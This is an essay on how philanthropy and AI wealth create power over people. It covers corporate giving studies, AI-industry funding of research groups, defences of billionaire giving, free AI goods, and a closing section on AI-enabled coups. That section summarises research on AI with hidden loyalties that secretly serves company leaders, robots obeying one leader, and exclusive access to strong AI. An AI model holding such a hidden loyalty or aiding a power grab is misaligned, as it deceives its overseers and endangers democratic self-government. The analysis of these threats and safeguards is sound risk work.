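In *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), the political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings argues that even effective and well-meant gifts can create bad relationships between people. Her two main worries are paternalism, in which donors replace recipients' judgment about what is good for them with their own, and subordination, in which people come to depend on a donor they cannot question as an equal.

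The American railway-car maker George Pullman provided for his workers in a way that also gave him power over them. In the 1880s he built them a town near Chicago with good houses, parks and a library, and he kept saloons out because he thought drink was bad for them. He owned the houses as well as the factory. When he cut wages in 1893 and 1894 he did not cut rents, and his tenants had no vote on either. The houses were better than most workers could find elsewhere, so a count of benefits can miss the complaint about his power over the people who lived in them.

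This worry gives donors a reason to give money with few conditions, or to let recipients help decide how to spend it. It applies less to a gift like a malaria vaccine, which people can refuse and which does not require them to live as the donor prefers. Some conditions also protect recipients, for example by preventing the head of a charity from spending a grant on travel.

The philosopher Theodore Lechterman focuses more on citizens as a group, arguing in *The Tyranny of Generosity* (2022) that people in a democracy should decide matters of common concern together, as equals. Suppose a donor pays for all of a city's schools and runs them superbly. Residents might have no complaints about the classrooms, but they would have lost control of an important part of their shared life. If the donor changed course, they could ask for a different decision but not require one. They would be like the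 person with a kind master in Pettit's example, except that they could still tax themselves and open their own schools.

Lechterman's argument is strongest for services a society owes to everyone, such as basic education. It is weaker for an opera house or an unusual line of research, which the public may never have wanted to decide about. The argument also assumes that the public is able to decide. If a government has abandoned a region, a donor who pays for a clinic there takes very little away from anyone's self-government.

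### Evidence that corporate gifts follow political interests

Gifts can give donors power even when they aren't trying to buy favours. It is hard to establish whether companies also use charity to buy influence, because they have innocent reasons to give money where they do business. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* by looking at changes in congressional committees.

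One study examined 324 foundations linked to large American companies between 1998 and 2014. It counted how many of the issues each company lobbied on were handled by the committees of each member of the House of Representatives. When that number rose, the company's foundation gave more to charities in the member's district, and its political action committee (PAC), which makes campaign donations, gave more to the member. Both kinds of giving to a district fell when its member left Congress, and later recovered. A nonprofit with a member of Congress on its board was also more than four times as likely as other nonprofits to receive a corporate foundation grant, after allowing for size, sector and state.

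To estimate how much corporate charity was political, the economists assumed that all PAC money was political and compared how strongly each kind of giving responded to the overlap in issues. For each 1% increase in overlap, charitable giving rose by 0.040% and PAC donations by 0.637%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an estimated political share of 6.3%. That share of the roughly $18 billion that American companies gave to charity in 2014 is $1.13 billion, about 2.5 times what PACs gave to candidates in a year and 35% of spending on federal lobbying.

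The pattern in the grants is more convincing than the dollar figure. The 6.3% estimate depends on the assumption that a committee seat makes charity and campaign money more useful by the same proportion. If the increase is twice as large for campaign money, the estimate doubles to 12.6%. The total also applies a result from foundations to all corporate giving, most of which does not go through them. On either estimate, most corporate charity has no political motive of this kind. The study did not measure what companies got in return.

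Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021), in *Hall of Mirrors*, came closer to measuring what donors get in return. American agencies must publish most proposed regulations and consider public comments on them. The economists collected comments from 2003 to 2016 and matched them with grants from corporate foundations. After a company's foundation gave to a nonprofit, the nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment in the following year on a rule that the company had also commented on. Its comments resembled the company's in wording more than other groups' comments did, and more than its own usually did. When a company's recent grantees had commented on a rule, the agency's discussion of the final version was closer to the company's comment.

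These results may mean that nonprofits change what they say in return for money, or that companies find groups that already agree with them and help those groups speak. The economists point out that the second, more innocent explanation requires companies to time their grants very precisely. They also argue that regulators can be misled even if no nonprofit changes its mind, because an official who sees support from an apparently independent group doesn't know that the company paid to amplify it. But a regulator might echo a company's comment because the comment was good, so similar wording doesn't prove that the grant changed the rule.

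Some cases are consistent with donors using gifts to gain influence. The Florida branch of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, received $225,000 from the utility Florida Power and Light. In 2014, while the company was asking regulators to weaken energy-efficiency goals, the branch filed comments that copied the company's lobbying material. The regulators cut the goals by 90%. Peabody Coal stopped funding the NAACP's St Louis branch after it criticised coal, and told the branch's president, "We only give money to our friends".

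Both studies cover corporate foundations only. Companies do not have to disclose gifts they make directly, and the economists could not trace executives' personal giving. This limitation matters for AI because much of the expected money will come from the personal fortunes of founders and staff.

### Research and safety groups that depend on AI money

The best-known case in the technology industry concerns New America, a think tank in Washington. In 2017, *The New York Times* reported that Google, its then executive chairman Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation had given the think tank more than $21 million. That summer Barry Lynn, who led its research on monopolies, praised the European Union for fining Google, and within about two months New America had parted with his team. Its president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, denied that Google had any part in this and said that Lynn had not been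 open with colleagues. Outsiders cannot determine who was right, and this uncertainty is a drawback of such funding even when the funder does nothing wrong.

Universities depend on the industry too. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, examined computer science departments at four leading universities and found that more than half of the professors whose funding could be traced had received money from large technology companies. The paper compared this with the tobacco industry's funding of health research. The comparison suggests a risk, but a count of grants cannot show that the money changed anyone's conclusions. According to Inside Philanthropy, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a prominent investor in AI, and his wife Laura have supported Reich's post at Stanford. Reich still went on to write a book against the power of rich donors.

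Undisclosed funding has already caused trouble in AI testing. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, introduced FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, in November 2024. It did not disclose that OpenAI had paid for the test until December, when OpenAI announced a record score on it. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known it was involved. Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, admitted that it should have been more open, and withheld a set of problems from OpenAI. Nobody showed that OpenAI had cheated, but people reading the score could not take into account a connection they didn't know about. Regulators face much the same problem with comments from company-funded nonprofits.

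Donors have also used gifts to gain influence over an AI company. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a funder backed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, pledged $30 million to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit. As part of the deal, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. The funder said openly that it wanted OpenAI to take safety seriously and expected the partnership to matter more than the money. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to the sister of Dario Amodei, an OpenAI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy and later co-founded Anthropic. Reich's objection applies even though people who fear reckless AI companies may be glad that a cautious donor had a board seat, because the public had no say in who the donor was or what counted as caution.

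Anthropic's listing could make this dependence much greater. Many of its employees have long-standing ties to AI safety groups, and some of those groups may soon get large parts of their budgets from people whose wealth depends on Anthropic's share price. Even without a threat from the company, a group's director might hesitate to publish a report that could reduce next year's donations. Gifts through donor-advised funds can also be anonymous, so readers of the report might never learn of the connection. However, staff who disagree with one another and give separately would pose less danger than a single corporate foundation, and people who care about safety may want to fund the company's critics.

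*Hall of Mirrors* offers only limited guidance on how such groups would behave. The link between grants and comments was stronger in industries dominated by a few companies, as frontier AI is. Research and policy groups seemed less likely than other nonprofits to comment because of a donation, but this result was only marginally significant.

Some recipients have set limits on what they accept. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has said that it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Refusing payment removes the most obvious pressure, but METR still needs access to unreleased models, which a company can withdraw.

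## The case for founders, donors and free public goods

Defenders of founders and donors can accept that a billionaire has more political influence than a bus driver, but they object that general distrust ignores the good such people do. People who got rich by making something useful have usually left most of its value with their customers, they say, and many then pay for causes that governments ignore. AI companies also offer scientific data, models and chatbots for free. On this view, treating such people as a threat is unfair, and it gives them less reason to build or give because they meet suspicion whatever they do.

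### How much innovators keep

In May 2026 the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said that nobody can earn a billion dollars. She argued that people with that much money must have gained market power, broken rules or underpaid their workers. In response, the Hoover Institution, a Stanford research centre that generally favours free markets, published a defence of Elon Musk's fortune. It cited *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), in which the Yale economist and Nobel laureate William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the social value of new technology between 1948 and 2001.

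Schumpeterian profits are the extra profits a firm makes because rivals cannot yet match something new it has. Nordhaus studied American business outside farming, reasoning that gains from new technology would raise profits along with productivity if innovators kept them, and lower prices if they did not. He estimated that innovators first capture about 7% of an innovation's value, and that competition then reduces their remaining share by about a fifth each year.

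Suppose a new process permanently saves the economy $100 million a year. The innovator gets $7 million in the first year and 20% less each year after that. If we discount future money at 9% a year, the innovator's share is worth about $26 million today and the whole saving about $1.2 billion, so the innovator keeps 2.2%.

The Hoover essay reaches a similar figure with an imaginary household product that costs $1.80 to make and sells for $2. An inventor cuts the cost to $1.50, charges $1.90, takes half the American market and makes $1.39 billion in a year. Rivals then copy the method, the price falls to $1.70, and customers save about $2.09 billion a year for the next twenty years. The inventor gets 3.2% of the total gain. That share depends heavily on how fast rivals copy the method. If copying took ten of the twenty years, the same arithmetic would give the inventor about 36%.

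### Why the average may not fit AI

An economy-wide average includes many firms whose rivals caught up quickly, and those firms rarely make anyone a billionaire. Nordhaus's data also end before Google or Facebook sold shares to the public. A rival to a social network can fail even with equally good software, because people want to be where their friends are.

Nordhaus used his estimate to question the technology boom of the late 1990s. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* describes his calculation that "new economy" companies might have gained about $6 trillion in value, close to their actual gain, if they could keep 90% of the value they created. Nothing in the postwar record came near that share. A high share price partly reflects investors' expectation that rivals will not catch up. Defenders therefore cannot easily cite both the size of AI fortunes and the 2.2% estimate, unless AI creates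 so much value that even a small share is worth trillions, as many of them believe it will.

Economists disagree about whether American companies in general have become better at keeping the gains. In *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2019) estimated that the average markup, the percentage by which price exceeds the cost of making one more unit, rose from 21% in 1980 to 61%. Firms with the highest markups drove the rise, and the median markup did not change. In a comment on the paper, Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026) found that the result depends on leaving out 27% of the available observations. When those are included, the increase is smaller until late in the period and comes almost entirely from finance and insurance.

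AI companies may or may not keep much of the value they create. In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur expect competition to push the price of running a model down towards its cost, since several companies make models of similar quality and customers can switch easily. Railways and airlines also created enormous value for others while earning thin profits. But Narayanan and Kapur expect AI companies to avoid this by selling products that customers can't easily leave, such as an AI agent that works with every team in a company and picks up knowledge nobody has written down. Business software companies have used similar methods to keep gross margins of 75% or more for decades. Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply that some market power might be good, because the hope of monopoly profits gives companies a reason to innovate, which is also the reasoning behind patents.

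Taking only a small share of the gains does not show that a founder deserves the money, either. The American blogger Scott Alexander raised this problem in the comments below his defence of rich donors, *Against Against Billionaire Philanthropy* (2019). If Jeff Bezos hadn't built a central online shop, someone else probably would have, so society may owe him only for being a little faster or better than the runner-up. A commenter replied that Amazon was not first in most of its markets, and that many companies with a head start failed to do the same.

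### Alexander's defence of billionaires' giving

Alexander makes eleven arguments in the essay, mostly in reply to Rob Reich and other critics of large foundations. First, he argues that billionaires will spend their money on luxuries instead of giving it away if only their gifts attract criticism. Mark Zuckerberg was criticized for years for giving $100 million to schools in Newark, while Alexander had not heard of his $59 million mansion at Lake Tahoe. Second, he argues that less giving would be a terrible result even for someone who cares a lot about inequality, because the Gates Foundation may have saved ten million lives. Third, he disputes that donors receive nothing but flattery. In a small sample of popular tweets about the Newark gift, he counted 19 negative and 2 positive, although 15 of 25 tweets about Bill Gates's work on malaria were positive.

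The incentive argument is plausible, but the essay names no donor who gave less after being criticised. Critics can also avoid the problem fairly easily by criticising spending on mansions too.

Fourth, Alexander considers how the government would spend the money if it taxed it instead. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have helped poor defendants pay bail, and he thinks the government would have spent the same money on more prosecutors and prison guards. Fifth, he claims that donors choose better causes even when the government means well. By his calculation, about 25% of billionaires' giving went to global health and development, compared with 0.9% of the federal budget.

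One of his examples for this claim is misleading. He compares a $600 million climate pledge by the foundation of William Hewlett, co-founder of Hewlett-Packard, with federal climate spending of about $369 million a year, and calls the pledge "one gift by one guy". The pledge covered five years, so its yearly amount was about a third of his federal figure. Hewlett had also died in 2001, so the gift is a good example of Reich's complaint that foundations let the dead direct money.

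Alexander's sixth argument is that voters seem to like donors more than their representatives. Congress had a 19% approval rating at the time, and Gates had 76%. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that whatever Congress does is the popular will, but it does not make Gates accountable. The seventh argument responds to people who tell donors to reform the government rather than go around it. Alexander compares this advice to asking someone who feeds starving children to give the money to the Church of Scientology instead and campaign for it to improve.

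Eighth, Alexander argues that philanthropy is too small to be frightening. Billionaires gave about $10 billion a year, while the federal government spent $4 trillion. The ratio had barely changed by 2024, when the top 50 donors gave $16 billion and the federal budget was almost $7 trillion, according to *Are billionaire philanthropists effective in their altruism*. But this argument is in tension with his earlier one that a single foundation could outspend the government on climate. A donor whose giving is tiny next to the whole budget can still be the largest funder in a neglected field, which is where he most wants donors to work.

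Alexander's ninth argument, about pluralism, is stronger. When President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for stem cell research in 2001, private donors helped sustain the field, and the heiress Katharine McCormick paid for research that led to the contraceptive pill. His tenth is that a better president would not solve the problem, since any system that sends all its money through one institution fails whenever that institution does. In his last, he says that pluralism and representation are secondary, and that the main reason to protect billionaires' giving is the number of lives it saves.

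A commenter on the essay objected that the line between charity and political spending is blurry. Alexander's own examples include a California ballot measure against small cages for farm animals, which Moskovitz and Tuna helped fund. But the final decision rested with voters, who passed the measure.

### What global health donations have achieved

Alexander's figure of ten million lives is his own cautious reading of press reports, and credit is hard to divide because the Gates Foundation usually works alongside governments. The evidence for particular programmes is better. In a 2018 review for Cochrane, which collects medical evidence, Joseph Pryce, Marty Richardson and Christian Lengeler combined the results of randomised trials of insecticide-treated bed nets. The nets reduced deaths among young children by 17%, saving 5.6 lives a year for every 1,000 children protected. Many of these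 trials took place in the 1990s, when more children died, so the same percentage would save fewer lives today.

GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, takes such changes into account and has put the cost of saving a life with nets at roughly $5,500. Moskovitz and Tuna's funder, now called Coefficient Giving, increased its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July 2026, AsiaOne reported. At that cost per life, $1 billion would save about 180,000 people. The real number could be quite different, because GiveWell also funds other programmes and the cheapest opportunities run out.

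Donors can also save lives without deciding what poor people need, which is a good reply to the worry about paternalism. The charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,000 poor households in randomly chosen villages in rural Kenya, and the families could spend the money as they liked. In *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* (2025), Michael Walker, Edward Miguel and colleagues found that infant deaths among recipients fell by almost half.

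States also contribute heavily to global health. The US government estimates that PEPFAR, its programme against HIV, has saved about 25 million lives since 2003, more than Alexander credits to Gates. But the government cut much of its foreign aid in 2025, and private donors could replace only a fraction of it. This supports Alexander's tenth argument, about relying on one institution, but it also shows how little donors can do when a large state withdraws.

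### AlphaFold and open-weight models

AI companies give some things away without going through a charity. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, and a protein's shape does much to determine its function. Finding a single shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI, a bioinformatics institute in England funded mainly by public money, publish more than 200 million of these predictions in a free database.

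About 4.5 million users had visited the AlphaFold database website by November 2025, according to *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues, 2025). EMBL's *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold database* gives 3.4 million users in 190 countries, so the two probably count users differently.

This database is a public good in the strict economic sense. One scientist's download leaves no less for anyone else, and the licence lets anyone, even a rival drug company, use the data as long as they give credit. If Google closed the website, people could keep using and sharing their copies.

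The public had already paid for part of AlphaFold. Bertoni and colleagues acknowledge that it relied on decades of research and on open collections such as the Protein Data Bank, where scientists deposit the protein structures they find. A defender can fairly reply that the data bank was open to everyone and that Google DeepMind gave the results back to the public.

A gift of this kind also needs upkeep. In *The Aging of the AlphaFold Database*, Tsitsa, Conev and colleagues (2025) report that by June 2025, 631 of the database's 20,504 full-length human structures conflicted with current protein records. A later release updated the database to match the records again.

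A company that gives away one tool has not committed to giving away the next. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs (2026), a drug company owned by Alphabet, announced a system that makes more accurate predictions than AlphaFold 3. Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI* reported that the company was keeping the system to itself, which left scientists who build open tools guessing how it works. A company that develops drugs needs to recover its costs, so keeping the system private is not a betrayal. But researchers can't plan their work on the assumption that the owner will keep sharing its tools.

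Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, come close to being public goods. Meta counted a billion downloads of its Llama models by March 2025. Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use the models, because one developer may download a model many times and nobody tracks what people run on their own machines. A company can stop releasing new models but can't recall the old ones. Its licence may still exclude some users. Meta required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission. Running a large model also takes expensive chips, so a free download can be useless to someone with only a laptop.

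Open-weight models may benefit people who never download one. *Three theses on AI value capture* compares MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese open-weight model that cost $1.15 per million output tokens (fragments of words), with Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model that cost $25. Customers who can manage with a weaker model can switch to a cheaper one, which limits what the leading companies can charge everyone.

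### What free chatbots are worth

The company that owns a free chatbot can withdraw it, limit it or add advertisements whenever it likes. The company runs the chatbot on its own computers, and every answer uses capacity that could have served someone else. Free chatbots are still useful to a great many people. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025, and in a March 2026 survey of American users, 74.5% had no paid subscription (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026, *What is Generative AI Worth?*).

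The economists estimated consumer surplus, the value people get from something beyond what they pay for it. They offered each of about 1,900 users a random sum between $1 and $500 to give up all AI tools for a month. From the share who accepted at each price, they estimated that the average user would want $124.50. Multiplying that by 115 million adult users and twelve months gives about $172 billion a year in the United States. By July 2026 the figure had reached $183 billion, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*. The number of users had grown since March, while the value per user had fallen slightly.

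Most of this value goes to a minority of users. In March, half of users would have given up every AI tool for about $11 a month or less. The offers were hypothetical, and people who answer online surveys may like AI more than others do. But 12% of users refused even $500, and the economists capped everyone's value at that amount, which lowers the average. The estimate also leaves out wider effects on society, such as lost expertise or faster scientific discovery.

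The question was about losing every AI tool at once. If a single company closed its free chatbot, most users could switch to another, so no company can claim to have given the public anything close to $183 billion on its own.

Collis calculated that consumers received about 93% of the welfare gains from generative AI in 2024, with roughly $97 billion in consumer surplus compared with $7 billion in company revenue. This seems to fit Nordhaus's finding, but the figures cover only one year. The companies were still spending heavily to attract customers, and Narayanan and Kapur expect most of the companies' income to come from businesses rather than consumers. If prices rise once customers depend on the tools, the companies' share of the gains will rise too.

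### Why companies give things away

Free products can help a company win a market. Users form habits, some later pay, and their conversations may help train the next model. A small rival may not be able to afford the same giveaway. A free product is still useful to its users, but because the company also benefits, it should get less credit for generosity.

Defenders also think the worry about data is out of date. Goldstein and Salib argue that AI companies now compete to build the best virtual environments in which models can learn by doing, rather than to amass the most training data, and that a free chatbot's records give less of an advantage in this competition. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, finds that the market for models has been dynamic over the past three years but that risks to competition remain in other parts of the industry.

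The complaint from writers and artists is harder to answer. AI companies have largely taken material from the internet without consent, payment or credit, as *Market Design for AI* (2026) points out, and this weakens creators' reasons to make more. Paying for material does not always help the people who made it. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) examined 73 data deals and found that only six mentioned sharing revenue with contributors.

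In 2025 an American judge, William Alsup, ruled that Anthropic could legally train its models on books it had bought, but not that it could keep a library of pirated ones. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' lawsuit. Defenders can point to the ruling on training and add that human writers also learn by reading. They can also say that the public gets a useful tool in return, although a novelist who loses sales gains little from a free chatbot.

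### Benefits without a say

As in Pullman's town, people can benefit from something without any say in how its owner runs it. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that many can benefit while only a few make the decisions and keep the profits. He sees the greatest risk where people need a service, cannot easily replace the provider, cannot see how it makes decisions and cannot effectively challenge them.

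By this test, the AlphaFold database is fairly harmless because anyone can keep a copy. A chatbot is more worrying, though less so while users can switch to a rival in minutes. The argument that markets hold business leaders to account works well for chatbot users now, but it will weaken if companies make their products hard to leave.

It works least well for people with no alternative. The Hoover Institution essay praises SpaceX for offering Starlink to Iranians, whose government heavily censors the internet. Iranians who rely on the service have no say over whether Musk keeps it running, but they might reasonably prefer it to waiting for a provider that answers to them.

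## Why advanced AI could make concentrated control more dangerous

George Pullman could set his workers' rents, but he needed those workers to build his railway cars. When they went on strike in 1894, railway workers across much of the United States refused to handle trains that carried his cars. The strike failed after President Grover Cleveland sent soldiers to break it, but Cleveland also depended on other people, because the soldiers had to be willing to obey him.

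Owners and rulers have always relied on workers, officials and soldiers who could refuse to cooperate. Some researchers fear that advanced AI could one day end this dependence by doing all of these people's jobs. The technology executives who "fear their employees", in the phrase Kotkin reported, would have much less reason to do so if AI did the engineering.

### Why it matters that people can refuse

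In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp, a German nationalist politician, seized Berlin with the help of right-wing troops. Workers held a general strike, many civil servants ignored his orders, and he fled after four days. The organisers of the 1991 coup in Moscow gave up after three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Dictators who do take power still need to keep enough people willing to serve them.

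*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the question of whether AI systems that control dangerous weapons could allow this kind of disobedience. The paper predicts that commanders will favour AI over human operators because it is faster and may be cheaper.

Soldiers' refusal to follow orders can also help a coup. Most German army commanders declined to defend the elected government against Kapp's troops. Robots that reliably obeyed the constitution would have defended it. So how dangerous it is to replace soldiers with machines depends on whom the machines obey and who can change that.

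### How AI could help a small group seize power

The most detailed account of this danger is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They consider AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. They say such AI would be far more capable than the systems of April 2025, and they describe three risk factors.

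One danger is AI that openly obeys a single leader. A head of state who commands the armed forces has a legitimate reason to want military robots to follow orders. Designers might train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state without deciding which comes first when the two conflict, and under threat of war, the military could deploy them before anyone settled the question. The robots would not have to replace the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. In civilian government, a leader could use obedient AI to replace officials who might delay an illegal order or tell a journalist about it.

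AI could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. Forethought thinks the leaders of an AI company are the people most likely to arrange this, although officials, senior employees and foreign governments might also try. In 2025, this kind of deception was basic and easy to detect, and detection methods may improve. But an auditor may have weaker AI than the company it is auditing, or too little access to the company's systems.

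The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, where a few people can use much stronger AI than everyone else. This would be dangerous even if no army or ministry had adopted AI, since those few could use it to plan a takeover or break into computer systems. Companies already use new models internally before releasing them, and they have good reasons to withhold dangerous abilities from the public. A chief executive might demand unrestricted use that other staff do not get. If AI then replaced most of the research staff, few people would be left to notice what the chief executive was doing.

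These risk factors can reinforce one another. For example, a president with exclusive access to excellent strategic advice could use it to get obedient systems adopted across the government.

Forethought says company leaders, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt such a coup. No one has carried one out, and the report's scenarios are hypothetical, so it can't establish how likely a coup is, only how one might work. Davidson and Finnveden did most of the research while working for Open Philanthropy, so Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune paid for much of the work behind a leading warning about concentrated power. This is a good example for defenders of philanthropy who say that donors support work governments neglect.

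### The proposed safeguards

Forethought recommends rules on how people may use AI, technical measures to enforce those rules, and arrangements that give several parties the means to stop a coup:

- AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help anyone evade a company's security or create a hidden loyalty.
- No single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup, and armed forces should use AI from several independent developers.
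- Independent auditors should check models for hidden loyalties, and security should hold even against a company's most senior executives.
- Companies should tell staff, officials and legislators from all major parties what their most capable models can do, including models they use only internally.
- Companies should make useful abilities such as strategic planning widely available, but let only a limited group of trusted parties use dangerous ones.

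An instruction to follow the law can be hard to apply. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may disagree about what the law requires, and a military AI would have to side with one of them. A rule that made AI refuse every doubtful order could also make it useless in an emergency.

A powerful leader might remove the safeguards. Forethought replies that some safeguards, such as the terms on which a company supplies AI to a government, can't be changed without another party's consent. It also expects many leaders to consider seizing power only if an easy opportunity appears. This is plausible, and even modest safeguards could deter such leaders, but they would offer little protection against a determined one.

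Companies have started to write some rules of this kind. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution, and many passages in it guard against concentration of power, according to *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. But *Claude's Constitution* (2026) covers Anthropic's main, general-access models, and some of the company's specialised models do not fully fit it. This exception matters because Forethought worries most about AI that the public never gets to use.

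### Slower ways for power to concentrate

*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes how economic change and a loss of shared understanding could put a small group in control without a coup.

Large projects have always needed many willing people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million workers. If AI did most of this work, a few people could run enormous projects without persuading anyone else that the projects were worthwhile. More of the economy's income would go to owners rather than workers, and owners could spend some of it on politics.

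In the most extreme scenario, one company or country would keep growing faster than everyone else until it was richer than the rest of the world combined. No company today earns even 1% of the world's output. A company that started at 1% and doubled in size every year relative to everyone else would need nearly seven years to pass half. Meanwhile, rivals would have to fail to copy it, governments would have to leave its profits largely alone, and it would have to keep most of the value it created. Nordhaus estimated that past innovators kept only about 2% of that value, which makes this look unlikely, although he was not studying a technology like AI that can replace most workers.

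The loss of shared understanding is the least studied of the dangers in the profile. Companies may keep their most advanced work secret, and events may move too fast for people to follow without help from AI. People may come to rely on chatbots whose advice favours the companies that made them. In a fictional scenario in the profile, citizens ask their AI advisers about a merger between two AI companies, and the companies' models persuade them that the merger serves the national interest.

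Today a suspicious user can ask chatbots from several companies the same question. Comparing the answers helps the user notice bias in favour of one company, but it helps much less on a question where all the companies want the same answer, such as whether to regulate them.

AI can help a government control people well before it surpasses human experts. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared AI systems under different kinds of government and found that several features helped authoritarian control in all of them. These included pooling large amounts of personal data, relying too heavily on automated decisions and leaving gaps in oversight. These features could help even when the systems were neither advanced nor very accurate.

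### Governments that no longer need their citizens' work

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have stayed in line with human interests only because they needed people to take part. As AI replaces people, companies gain money and influence that they can use to win support for replacing more people. Nobody has to plan this, and companies that hold back may lose out to competitors.

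*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) applies a similar idea to taxes. A government that taxes wages has a financial reason to build schools and keep people healthy, because skilled, healthy workers earn more. If most of its revenue came from AI companies, it would lose that reason. Drago and Laine compare this to the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

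Oil states differ greatly in how they treat their people. *The Intelligence Curse* cites a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Each country earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each was ruled by a single autocrat throughout that period. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

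Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats in oil states share oil revenue when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine think AI could remove that fear by making surveillance much more effective and giving the state cheap armed drones. Citizens would then depend on the ruler's goodwill, like the slave with a kind master in Pettit's example.

Norway avoided the curse. Its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per person, and the country was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite a study which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that fairly democratic ones did not. Drago and Laine still doubt that many countries could copy Norway quickly.

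Their argument gives too little weight to voting. Democracies spend a great deal on pensioners, most of whom no longer work, and politicians are afraid to cut pensions because pensioners vote. People can therefore lose their value as workers without losing their political power, as long as elections remain fair and politicians depend on winning them. The argument is stronger for autocracies, and for countries whose workers lose their jobs to foreign AI. All five leading companies are American-owned, so the United States could tax their profits far more easily than most other countries.

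### What 272 experts believe

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) shows how seriously people who work on AI risk take concentrated power. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study involved 272 experts from 37 countries and ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. 214 of the experts completed every round.

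For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations carry on as they are, and again assuming that these bodies take "pragmatic and cost-effective" steps. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

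Panellists put the chance of catastrophic harm from power centralisation by 2030 at an average of 18.0% under business as usual (95% interval 12.1% to 24.8%) and 11% with pragmatic steps. In a separate question put to the whole panel, 23.5% chose power centralisation as one of the three risks that worried them most. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8%.

Saeri and colleagues defined the risk broadly enough to include an unfair distribution of AI's benefits and rising inequality, so the 18.0% is not the chance of a coup. Harm counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, cost more than $100 billion, or did intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. These outcomes differ greatly in severity. Musk's fortune alone fell by more than $200 billion between June and November 2026, more than twice the financial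 threshold, though the experts may not have had paper losses in mind. The researchers had planned a threshold of $10 billion but raised it after a pilot because some AI risks already cost more than that each year.

The percentages also describe beliefs, not how often such events happen. We can check a weather forecaster's 18% chance of rain by counting how many days with that forecast were wet, but we can't check this figure the same way because there is no record of earlier cases. The interval of 12% to 25% shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not where the true probability is likely to lie.

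The panel's estimates are probably too high. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and the researchers note that specialists often give higher odds of extreme events than practised forecasters do. The panel gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even after pragmatic steps, which suggests that its estimates were high in general. Its ranking of the risks is more useful, and it placed power centralisation fourth for average severity, only 0.02 points behind the top three on a five-point scale.

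### Whether one company could pull far ahead

Exclusive access is a serious danger only if one developer gets well ahead of the others and stays there. Cotra (2026) observes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another for about two years. The best open-weight models are also only some months behind and are much cheaper to use, and the price of a given level of ability has been falling quickly.

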